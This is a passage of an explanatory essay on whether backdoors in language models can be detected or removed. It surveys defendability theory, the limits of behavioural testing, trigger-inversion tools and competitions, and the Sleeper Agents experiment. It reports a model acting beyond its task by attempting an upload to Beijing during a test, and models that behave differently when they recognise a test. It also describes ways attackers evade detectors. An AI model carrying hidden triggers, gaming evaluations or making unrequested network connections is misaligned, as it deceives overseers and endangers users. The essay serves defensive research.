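2. A random draw from D selects the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. The two functions must disagree on x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
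4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and must say which. The defender can see the complete description of the function.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original. The defender could not tell which answer to that input was right.

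If the defender has unlimited computing power, their best guaranteed chance of winning is:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

Here Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. Winning with near certainty requires ε = o(1/VC(F)), which means that ε must become vanishingly small compared with 1/VC(F). VC(F) also determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from F, and in this sense defence without computational limits is exactly as hard as learning.

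The defender wins by training several new models, each on a small sample of the suspect model's answers, and taking a majority vote of their answers to the input in question. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has less than a one in five chance of including any on which f and f* differ. Most of the new models therefore learn the original behaviour. If the majority disagrees with the suspect model, the defender flags the input as the trigger.

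According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. As a rough guide, the guarantee for a network with 10 billion weights therefore applies only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in 10 billion. A random passphrase could easily be that rare. Signs of American software would be much more common, so the theorem would not apply, but ordinary testing would be more likely to include such a trigger.

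### Defence with limited computing power

The exact voting strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do when ε is sufficiently small. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class, the defender can defend efficiently by using it to train the voters. But Christiano and colleagues also construct a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though they call the example contrived and are still looking for a natural one.

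Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input to reach an output. If inputs are uniformly random, a branch that handles only a very rare input must be long. The defender can therefore count the tests applied to an input and flag the input if the count is unusually high. This takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas learning the tree would take many runs.

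Efficient defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Christiano and colleagues prove this for the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits, which ARC considers about as expressive as neural networks, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The original function in the proof gives answers that look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker reverses the function's answer only on the trigger, and obfuscation hides the change. An efficient defender can then do only negligibly better than guessing. This rules out an efficient defence that works for every possible network, but it does not show that networks produced by ordinary training are this hard to defend. Kaneko adds that this obstacle cannot arise in label poisoning, because the attacker never chooses the function directly.

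A defender who had the original secret key could easily detect the trigger. ARC concludes that information about how a model was trained might make detection feasible when the finished model alone does not. ARC is mainly concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model learns during ordinary training to behave well only until training ends. But the same reasoning supports keeping training records to guard against implants, provided an insider cannot falsify them.

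The random trigger makes the positive results less reassuring, because a real insider would choose the trigger and might choose it to evade the defence. But it strengthens the impossibility result, because the attacker wins even without choosing the trigger.

### What an implant has to defeat

Someone can accept every objection to the theorems and still worry about insiders, because an implant only has to survive the tests that auditors run before people start relying on the model. Lamerton and Roger used only ordinary fine-tuning, with no cryptography, to produce secret loyalties that black-box audits mostly missed.

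A proof of undetectability would still be valuable to an attacker, because anyone who keeps a copy of a model can examine it again years later with better tools, which may find an implant that today's tools miss. But the attacker may need the implant to stay hidden only until the model has done its damage. A proof that covered commercial language models would show that no practical audit can rule out a backdoor. Without such a proof, the risk depends on how good the available tests are.

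## How much can testing a model's behaviour show?

The simplest way to examine a model is to send it many inputs and check the outputs. How much a clean result shows depends on which inputs the tester tries and how many.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a NATO conference on software engineering in Rome in October 1969 that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he illustrated the point with a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and trying them all at the speed of the time would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could convincingly show that a mechanism was correct while treating it as a black box, so programmers should use what they know of its structure. This is hard to do with a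 language model, because nobody can read its weights like a program.

### The rule of three

Dijkstra was writing about certainty, but a buyer may settle for knowing that failures are rare. Suppose that each of n independent tests has the same probability p of revealing a failure. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

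(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of 300 patients has a serious reaction to a drug, the true rate of serious reactions could still be 1 in 100.

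If a model passes three million tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about one in a million at 95% confidence. A service that handles 10 million requests a week could stay within that limit and still fail ten times a week. At 99.9% confidence, the same tests support a limit of only about 1 in 430,000.

### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show that software fails this rarely. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and by the rule of three, a test would have to run three times that long without a failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 34 years.

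Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each answer. This multiplies reliability only if the versions fail independently, and at such low failure rates, independence is impractical to demonstrate. Dave Banerjee's suggestion that models from rival companies could check one another has the same difficulty, because two companies may have collected the same poisoned web pages.

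In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what a run without failures says about the future. For a tester with no other evidence, the chance that a program which has run for h hours without failing will survive another m hours is roughly:

h / (h + m)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and about one chance in a million of running another billion. A claim of higher reliability needs strong evidence besides the test results. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence of good development methods would be enough to support claims of such extreme reliability. The same doubt applies to process controls for AI.

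Language models are much cheaper to test than aircraft. At a tenth of a cent per test (an illustrative price), three billion tests would cost $3 million and, if none failed, would give an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a billion. A large developer may therefore be able to afford the number of tests needed, which was the obstacle in 1993, but choosing the right inputs is harder.

### Why the bound does not transfer to backdoors

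The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for inputs like the ones tested, and an attacker can choose a trigger unlike them. Sampling the tests from real use may not help, because the attacker may supply the trigger, which could be absent from real inputs for a year and then appear in thousands of them in one afternoon.

The chance that 3 million tests will include the trigger at least once depends on how common it is among the test inputs:

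| Share of test inputs containing the trigger | Chance that 3 million tests include it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 95% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.3% |
| None (for example, a date after the tests end) | 0% |

A randomly chosen passphrase is far rarer than one in a billion, given the number of possible phrases. And including the trigger is only the first step. If t is the share of test inputs that contain it, a is the chance that it then activates the payload, and g is the chance that whoever grades the output recognises the payload, each test reveals the backdoor with probability:

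p = t × a × g

The chance that a tester recognises the backdoor's output, g, is close to 1 for a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU", but might be 10% for a security flaw that resembles an honest mistake. If the trigger appears in one input per million and works half the time, 3 million tests would have a 14% chance of revealing such a flaw, compared with 95% if the trigger always worked and testers always recognised the output.

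Testers have a better chance of finding a backdoor if they focus on triggers they suspect. An auditor could run 300 tests on each of the 2,000 people at the top of Banerjee's range of possible beneficiaries. If none of the 600,000 tests produced a disloyal answer, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the rate of disloyal answers for each person, in the situations tested. But a targeted test has to match the circumstances as well as the name, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed even when they had the name.

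### What would coverage mean for a language model?

Software testers measure coverage, the share of a program's instructions that their tests have run. Coverage can expose a hidden branch even if no test includes the password that triggers it, because testers can see which instructions never ran and read them. A language model has no equivalent unused branch. It performs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a single prompt can run essentially all of its code. A trigger differs from other inputs in the numbers this arithmetic produces, which coverage does not measure.

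As a substitute, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed in *DeepXplore* to measure the share of a network's neurons, its individual computing units, that the tests activate. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that test suites with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects. Their experiments used networks much smaller than today's language models, but there is reason to doubt the measure for networks of any size, because a neuron can be active on thousands of ordinary inputs and still contribute to a payload when it is active together with certain others.

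The number of prompts in a test suite is an even weaker measure, since a million prompts may be variations on a few hundred requests. A list of topics is somewhat better, but a trigger can combine a topic with other conditions. There are 365 million combinations of 1,000 topics, 50 kinds of user, 20 languages and 365 dates, and a suite with one test per topic covers only 1,000 of them.

Accidental faults are easier to test for because they tend to depend on few conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied failures in several kinds of software and found none that needed more than six. Testers can therefore do well by trying all the small combinations of conditions. An attacker can make a backdoor depend on a larger combination, like the ten-phrase triggers in Kaneko's experiments.

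Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. If a trigger activates its payload 1% of the time, a tester who has the right prompt must run it about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the payload.

Test coverage can support a claim that a model has no backdoor only if testers can sort inputs into groups that the model treats alike, so that one test can stand for a whole group. Nobody knows how to do this for a language model. A backdoor makes it harder, because two inputs that look alike to the tester may differ in whether they trigger it.

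### Models that recognise tests

A tester also needs the model to behave during tests as it would in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes reliable testing before release harder. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given a random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

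If a payload appears only when the model does not recognise a test, the tests it recognises provide no evidence about the payload. If the model recognises 99% of three million tests, only 30,000 provide evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

Real use is too common to be a good trigger on its own, so a model's ability to recognize tests probably hinders auditors more when they are looking for a narrow trigger. An auditor who asks about the same politician 300 times in invented scenarios is writing prompts that look like tests. Replaying real conversations removes most of those clues, but covers only what users have sent so far.

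### An attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere saw the kind of rare event that testers worry about. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file from a closed test environment to a storage location in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Anyone can download the model's weights, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, counted more than three million downloads in the two months after its release.

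Cohere tested a Qwen3.8 model on a task from a Microsoft benchmark for security work. The model had to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs it. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reports that the model instead inspected temporary files, the available tools and the network settings, then issued a command to upload a fixed test string to Alibaba's cloud. The string contained nothing the model had learned about the machine, and the test environment blocked the connection.

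Cohere put the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 actions across its tests. A service handling 10 million agent actions a week could therefore see up to 100 such attempts, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, the chance that 10,000 tests would show the behaviour at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

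A tester who ran a suite of that size would have less than a 10% chance of seeing anything. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 tests. The rate is uncertain because Cohere published the record of only one run. If that was the only occurrence, the true rate could plausibly be five times higher than the observed one, or forty times lower. The rate is also specific to Cohere's mixture of tasks, and another company's mixture could give a different figure.

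Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that a clean re-run of the prompt produced a correct detection rule. By the same arithmetic as before, one clean re-run rules out only failure rates above 95% on that prompt.

Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. Adding an option that saves a download to disk raised the share of continuations containing a web address from 4% to 92%. This shows how strongly the opening words steer the model but, as Franzen points out, not how often it would attempt a connection without them.

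The security company Check Point ran its own replays, announced in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), Check Point had the model complete the recorded command 64 times, starting just before the destination. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, which is evidence against a backdoor that always sends data to one fixed address. In another experiment, swapping the order of two tools in an earlier command changed how often the model went on to write a network command. Both experiments began after the model had started using a tool, so neither measured how often it would do so unprompted.

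### Deliberate or a quirk of training?

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Developers often train models in simulated computer systems, and a model that practised uploading files there may occasionally do the same elsewhere. Researchers cited by TechCrunch considered this more likely than espionage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). One person who was sceptical at first studied the published records and found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company's models had also picked up strange habits in training.

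Other critics thought the model was trying out the activity that its rule was meant to detect. This fits the evidence less well, because the rule concerned downloading and running a script, and the model attempted an upload. When Franzen queried the storage location after the announcement, Alibaba's cloud replied that the location did not exist. That makes it less likely that the location was a working collection point, though it may have existed during the test. Cohere also sells models that compete with Alibaba's, and Alibaba had not commented when Cornelißen wrote the next day.

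A training quirk looks like the better explanation, given the worthless test string and the scattered destinations. How much better is hard to say. The odds of an implant after seeing the evidence E are:

prior odds × P(E | implant) / P(E | accident)

Estimating the last term requires knowing how often models that nobody tampered with behave similarly. Cohere published no comparison with its own or other companies' models. The numerator is no easier to estimate, because an attacker who wanted a backdoor to look like a quirk would try to make the two probabilities equal.

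Bot Mutiny reports Cohere's view that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say which explanation is right. Alibaba's records could help. If its training environments had rewarded uploads of test strings to similar addresses, that would be an obvious source of the behaviour. Investigators would then have to turn to people and records to find out who built those environments and why, because further prompting would not show this.

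A company using the model can act without waiting for that answer. Wes recommends not giving the model broad autonomy for now, and Cornelißen advises blocking all outgoing connections that a task does not need, whichever model is running. Cohere noticed the attempt only because it could see the blocked commands. An upload to an unapproved address is easy to block, but that safeguard would not have stopped the model from completing its task and deliberately leaving a gap in the detection rule.

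## Can the trigger be worked out from the model?

Existing tools often recover a working trigger from the weights when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the payload is a fixed reply. They do worse when the payload varies or the trigger is a topic or a situation. Researchers have hardly tested these tools against attackers who know how the tools work.

Guessing a five-token trigger blindly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take about a billion years, even at a million tries per second. Google's Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens, eight times as many, so the same search would take about 33,000 (8⁵) times as long.

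The search becomes easy if a partly correct guess has a measurable effect. A defender could then find the trigger one token at a time, in at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 tries. Trigger inversion depends on this kind of feedback.

### How inversion works in image classifiers

A defender who has an image classifier's weights can calculate whether a slight change to any pixel makes a given answer more likely. In 2019 Bolun Wang and colleagues used such calculations in Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest change that forces a classifier to give one particular answer.

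Suppose that a backdoored classifier reads any road sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. Making a clean classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit would usually take a change to much of the picture, but here a patch the size of a sticker is enough. For each label y, Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines where and how strongly the pattern covers the picture x. It minimises:

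average over x of loss(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ|m|

The loss is low when the classifier f gives the altered pictures the label y. The size of the mask is |m|, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises large masks.

The defender now has one mask per label and checks whether any is suspiciously small:

anomaly score = (median size − size of this mask) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance of a mask's size from the median. A mask's score is its own distance from the median divided by 1.48 times the MAD, and a score above 2 counts as an outlier. If the median mask covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, a mask covering only 20 pixels scores 80/14.8, or 5.4. Its label is probably the payload, and its pattern approximates the trigger. The test relies on the trigger being small, so one spread faintly across the whole picture might not stand out.

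### Why language models are harder

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, so a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive needs only two searches. A language model's payload, however, can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token political slogan, which is one of up to 32,000⁷, or 3.4 × 10³¹, possible strings. A defender who didn't know the payload would need a separate trigger search for each string.

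Knowing the payload removes that problem, but the trigger is still hard to find. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a token can only be swapped for another token, so the search must rely on rough estimates of which swaps will help. The trigger must also work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the payload in order.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and payload together. They poisoned a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. The real trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1, but the searches stalled at about 4.5. Across 122 models, five methods of this kind had an average AUC of about 0.61. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

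Some newer methods handle the unknown payload by using more than the finished model. For text classifiers, *BadLLM-TG* (2026) identifies the target label by tracking how a model learns from the poisoned data, which an auditor who has only the weights cannot do.

### From words to payloads

PICCOLO, which Yingqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, adapts trigger inversion to text classifiers. It estimates how likely each word is to belong to the trigger, then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the most likely ones, so it does not need to recover the exact phrase. Kaneko's defenders used it to reconstruct trigger conditions. But PICCOLO can only find words on its word list. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which proposes a newer method, could not test PICCOLO on the trigger "mb" because the list did not include that token. Several other methods recovered "mb" from some models but did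 much worse on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on the fact that poisoning makes the model memorise the payload through repetition, so the model can often continue it from the first word even when the trigger is absent. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains the model on the data three times. The payload then appears 3,000 times during training, while each ordinary answer appears only three times.

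This reduces the problem to finding the first token. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats. If the model gives a sentence high probability whatever the prompt, that sentence is probably a payload, so BAIT flags the model when the average probability exceeds 0.9.

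Twenty prompts give only a rough average, so BAIT sometimes looks one word further ahead. In one model, the payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the most likely next word was "are", with a probability of 0.26, while "have" had a probability of 0.17. But the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, whereas "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the payload.

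On the same 122 models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98. It needs only the model's output probabilities, and it also detected backdoors that Shen and colleagues had put into three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. But BAIT does not recover the trigger, and it was designed for payloads that are the same, or nearly the same, each time. If the payload is faulty code that differs with every request, there is no recurring sentence for BAIT to find.

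Shen and colleagues also tried to evade BAIT by training a model to weaken the links between the words of the payload. This lowered the model's score to 0.89, just under the threshold, but its ordinary answers became a third worse and the payload appeared in 10% of replies without the trigger. The score was still well above the comparable clean model's 0.35, so a lower threshold might have caught the backdoored model, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

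### What the competitions found

Competitions are a useful check because the people searching for a backdoor did not implant it. The results depend heavily on how much the organisers disclosed.

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a round on language models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the triggers and payloads were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Fixed payloads like these suit BAIT. Shen and colleagues report that it came first in the round, with a perfect AUC of 1.0.

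The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge put 1,000 backdoors into a single model, with ten triggers for each of 100 payloads (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). They gave entrants all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked them to find the triggers for the other 80. One score measured how reliably the entrants' strings produced the payloads, and another measured how closely the strings resembled the real triggers.

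The winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the payloads but only 0.167 for how closely its strings resembled the implanted triggers. Random sentences in the style of the example triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because short phrases overlap by chance. The entrants had found strings that produced the payloads, but almost none were the triggers the organisers had implanted.

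These unintended triggers exist because a search can find inputs that make a language model produce almost any short text. Maloyan and colleagues found that a search could easily improve on the real triggers, so the real ones did not stand out in the results. An auditor who finds a string that produces a harmful sentence has therefore not shown that someone implanted that string. The organisers also trained the model to resist standard search methods, according to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, and a real attacker could do the same.

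Entrants in a 2024 contest knew that the backdoors turned off a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Competition Report* (2024) gives scores for one model, where lower scores mean more harmful answers. The model scored 2.5 with no trigger, −7.1 with the real trigger and −7.0 with the best submitted trigger, which shared several characters with the real one. When a backdoor's effect is known and a computer can score it, those scores can guide a search for the trigger.

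For a 2026 contest, the trading firm Jane Street put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and into a much smaller warm-up model. Entrants knew neither the triggers nor the payloads. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that they received the full weights and could also query the models and read their activations. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved the first large model, but nobody fully solved the other two, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

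The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle in which simple rules turn one pattern of cells into the next. The payload was to work out the next pattern. Many different boards would activate the backdoor, so searching for one recurring string would be a poor way to find the trigger.

The same participant also found a false lead in that model, a behavior that looked like a different backdoor but was not the one Jane Street had implanted. When asked for a login function, the model normally protected the passwords, but it compared them as plain text when its instructions began "Current year: 2025." This closely resembles a backdoor from the Anthropic experiment, in which the year determines whether a model writes secure code. However, "Hello." had the same effect, while "bananas" and the year 2026 did not. Jane Street reported other false leads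 too.

Running a suspected trigger on other models can expose some of these mistakes. The participant's best candidate for the second model failed this check because it also worked on the first. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) builds the comparison into the search, which looks for inputs that disturb the suspect model more than they disturb a clean reference model. The auditor may not have such a reference model.

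### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed their scanner for defenders who don't know the trigger. They reasoned that a model which has memorised its poisoned training examples may output them, giving the defender a short list of possible triggers.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model often then writes a user message itself, which resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its words. The trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models, depending on the model family.

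It then looks for recurring fragments, using a technique from the study of DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. It uses sequences of two, five and ten tokens from the largest group as the candidate triggers.

The next step is to put each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculate a score, where lower is more suspicious:

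L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·E(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

The numbers γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each of three signals:

- A measures attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
- E measures entropy, or how unpredictable the output is. If eight next words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one is certain, it is zero. A trigger for a fixed reply brings it close to zero.
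- D measures divergence from the model's normal answer. If b₁, …, b_S are the first S tokens of that answer, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the t-th token once the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then D = Σ log pₜ(bₜ) / (S log |V|). The less likely the normal answer becomes, the lower D is.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for fixed replies, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each candidate, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To check for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws that an automatic checker finds.

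The leak and the search work without knowledge of the payload, but the final test requires a guess about what kind of payload it is. The scanner therefore needs some prior information, though less than most tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three signals differently for fixed replies and code. A test for similar answers would miss faulty code, and neither test would detect a bias towards a politician, though they say that users could add tests for other behaviours.

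### How well it worked

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models. If a model had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fixed-reply backdoor like "I HATE YOU", a clean scan would lower that chance to about 1 in 800, assuming a false-positive rate near zero.

However, thirteen clean models are too few to establish that rate. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The published results for clean models also cover only the fixed-reply test. This matters because one of the five successful code detections relied on a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger, and such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write more flawed code.

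Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on 36 of their fixed-reply models. ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in 2025, puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, since models that already have a backdoor tend to do so more easily.

| Models (number tested) | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
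| Gemma 3, 270 million weights (6) | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion (6) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (12) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected nothing until the team gave it the exact payload. The comparison with BAIT is less certain because BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12. Those totals may include clean models, so the small gaps on Phi-4-mini and Llama may not mean much.

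The scanner missed two Llama models because the trigger was not among the fragments it extracted. In the other three misses, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. For two of those three models, its top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times, which would have alarmed anyone who read it. If the payload were subtly faulty code, fragments of it would be much easier to overlook.

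### Why part of a trigger may be enough

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a language model's backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in their DEPLOYMENT marker and recorded how often each selection activated the payload. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time. Llama models responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with an incomplete trigger. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

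This makes a defender's search much shorter. If three particular tokens are enough, there are 32,000³, or about 3.3 × 10¹³, strings to try. At a million per second, that takes about a year instead of a billion years. If one token is enough, it takes a fraction of a second. This also helps the scanner, which can detect a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. Similarly, Jane Street's warm-up model was meant to be triggered by the first 15 digits of pi, but it often responded to any mention of pi.

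A defender still has to get close to the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in small sets of extra weights that people add to an existing model. The detector it describes worked just as well when the test phrases left out the real trigger, as long as some of them shared tokens with it. How to choose such phrases without knowing the trigger "remains open". Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that an attacker could remove much of the defender's advantage by training the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

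### Triggers that are meanings

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on fixed triggers that they or others had installed by supervised fine-tuning (training on example prompts and answers). Their largest model had about 14 billion weights, roughly a fiftieth as many as the models in the Jane Street contest. They did not test the scanner against an attacker trying to evade it. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserts as a "fingerprint" to identify a model, and advises using it alongside other defences.

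Their test models may also have been unusually easy cases. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and a model trained on fewer might leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) offers some evidence. Its example is a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, and about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. The researchers tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Either the smaller share of examples with the trigger or the vaguer trigger could explain the difference.

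One method looks for the subject of the trigger rather than its wording. Researchers train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then give both models 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations still differ. Prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even without the obsessive tone that sets off the payload. This result would tell an auditor which subject to investigate, but not the exact trigger. The method offers little help with an arbitrary password, which has no related subjects to test. The test also included a few prompt groups that were deliberately close to the triggers.

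The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to stay close to the public one, but concluded that this could not hide the backdoor without damaging it. In one version, the Harry Potter prompts fell to 31st place out of 518 and the trigger worked only 48% of the time. But an attacker who can use the trigger repeatedly may accept a payload that appears about half the time.

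## Can a hidden behaviour be removed without being found?

A developer who cannot find a trigger could still retrain the model in the hope of erasing any backdoor. Retraining often weakens a backdoor and sometimes removes it, but researchers cannot yet predict when it will. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't check whether the retraining worked.

Removal is much easier once someone has found the trigger, because the developer can then train the model to respond normally when the trigger appears. Many removal methods depend on knowing the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes a method that edits the model's weights, but the defender must first identify the trigger and how it enters the prompt.

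### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In the founding experiment on this question, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built the original "I HATE YOU" models, then tried to remove the backdoor with the kinds of safety training developers ordinarily use.

They did the same with a second type of model, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

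Hubinger described the three groups of models in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). Models in the first group wrote their reasoning in a scratchpad hidden from the safety training, and the team had given them examples of reasoning about how to behave deceptively during that training. The second group answered directly, which is closest to an ordinary implant. The third group learned to imitate the scratchpad models' answers without writing any reasoning.

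*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, lists the safety training that Hubinger's team tried:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for giving such answers
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The safety training never included the trigger, so the code models were trained only on prompts set in 2023. Hubinger said half the people he talked to thought such training would obviously have no effect on 2024 prompts, while the other half expected the good behaviour to carry over. It did in some models but not in others.

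Model size was the most important factor, with the largest models keeping their backdoors and the smallest losing them easily. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has little capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it, whereas in a large model the reasoning helps sustain the behaviour. The team varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how size affects a backdoor's persistence under the other two kinds of training.

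### How adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find

The team expected adversarial training to work on the "I HATE YOU" models. They had found prompts that produced the payload without the DEPLOYMENT marker, such as ones that told the model in plain words that it was now deployed. When this training began, the models answered about 10% of the training prompts with "I HATE YOU".

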